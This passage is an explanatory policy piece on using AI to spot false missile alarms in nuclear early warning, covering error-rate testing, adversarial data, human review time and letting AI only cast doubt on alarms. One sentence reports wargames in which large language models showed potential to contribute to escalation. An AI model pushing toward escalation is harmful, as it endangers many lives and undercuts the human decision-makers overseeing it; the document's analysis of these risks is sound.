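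*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software could help identify false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. AI could also help a president compare tailored responses that he has no time to consider today, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. That use is riskier. Su and colleagues cite several studies and wargames in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, showed potential to contribute to escalation.

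Before relying on such a system, a government would need to know how often it mistakes a harmless event for an attack. In the earlier crisis example, a leader with fairly safe command needed evidence of about 9,900 to 1 before launching. To provide that evidence alone, the software would have to make this mistake less than once in 9,900 harmless events. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless events without a mistake. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. Counting each as one harmless event, the test would take about 12 years at that rate. The armed forces could run the software alongside the existing system without letting it influence decisions, and recordings of past events might shorten the wait.

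Even if such software scored perfectly, Michael Horowitz would still doubt how well it would perform in a real attack, with an enemy feeding it false data. Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly but lack the political context to judge whether it is a threat.

The time saved would also have to go to the leader. Kimball warns that faster processing may instead speed up the whole operation until people can't supervise it properly. A government could guard against this by setting a minimum period for human review, but a leader who expected to die within that period would be tempted to ignore it.

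One cautious approach would be to let AI cast doubt on an alarm but never raise one. This could help prevent a mistaken launch, but it could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. A government with safe command posts could accept that risk because it could still retaliate after an attack, while one with exposed command posts might be unable to.
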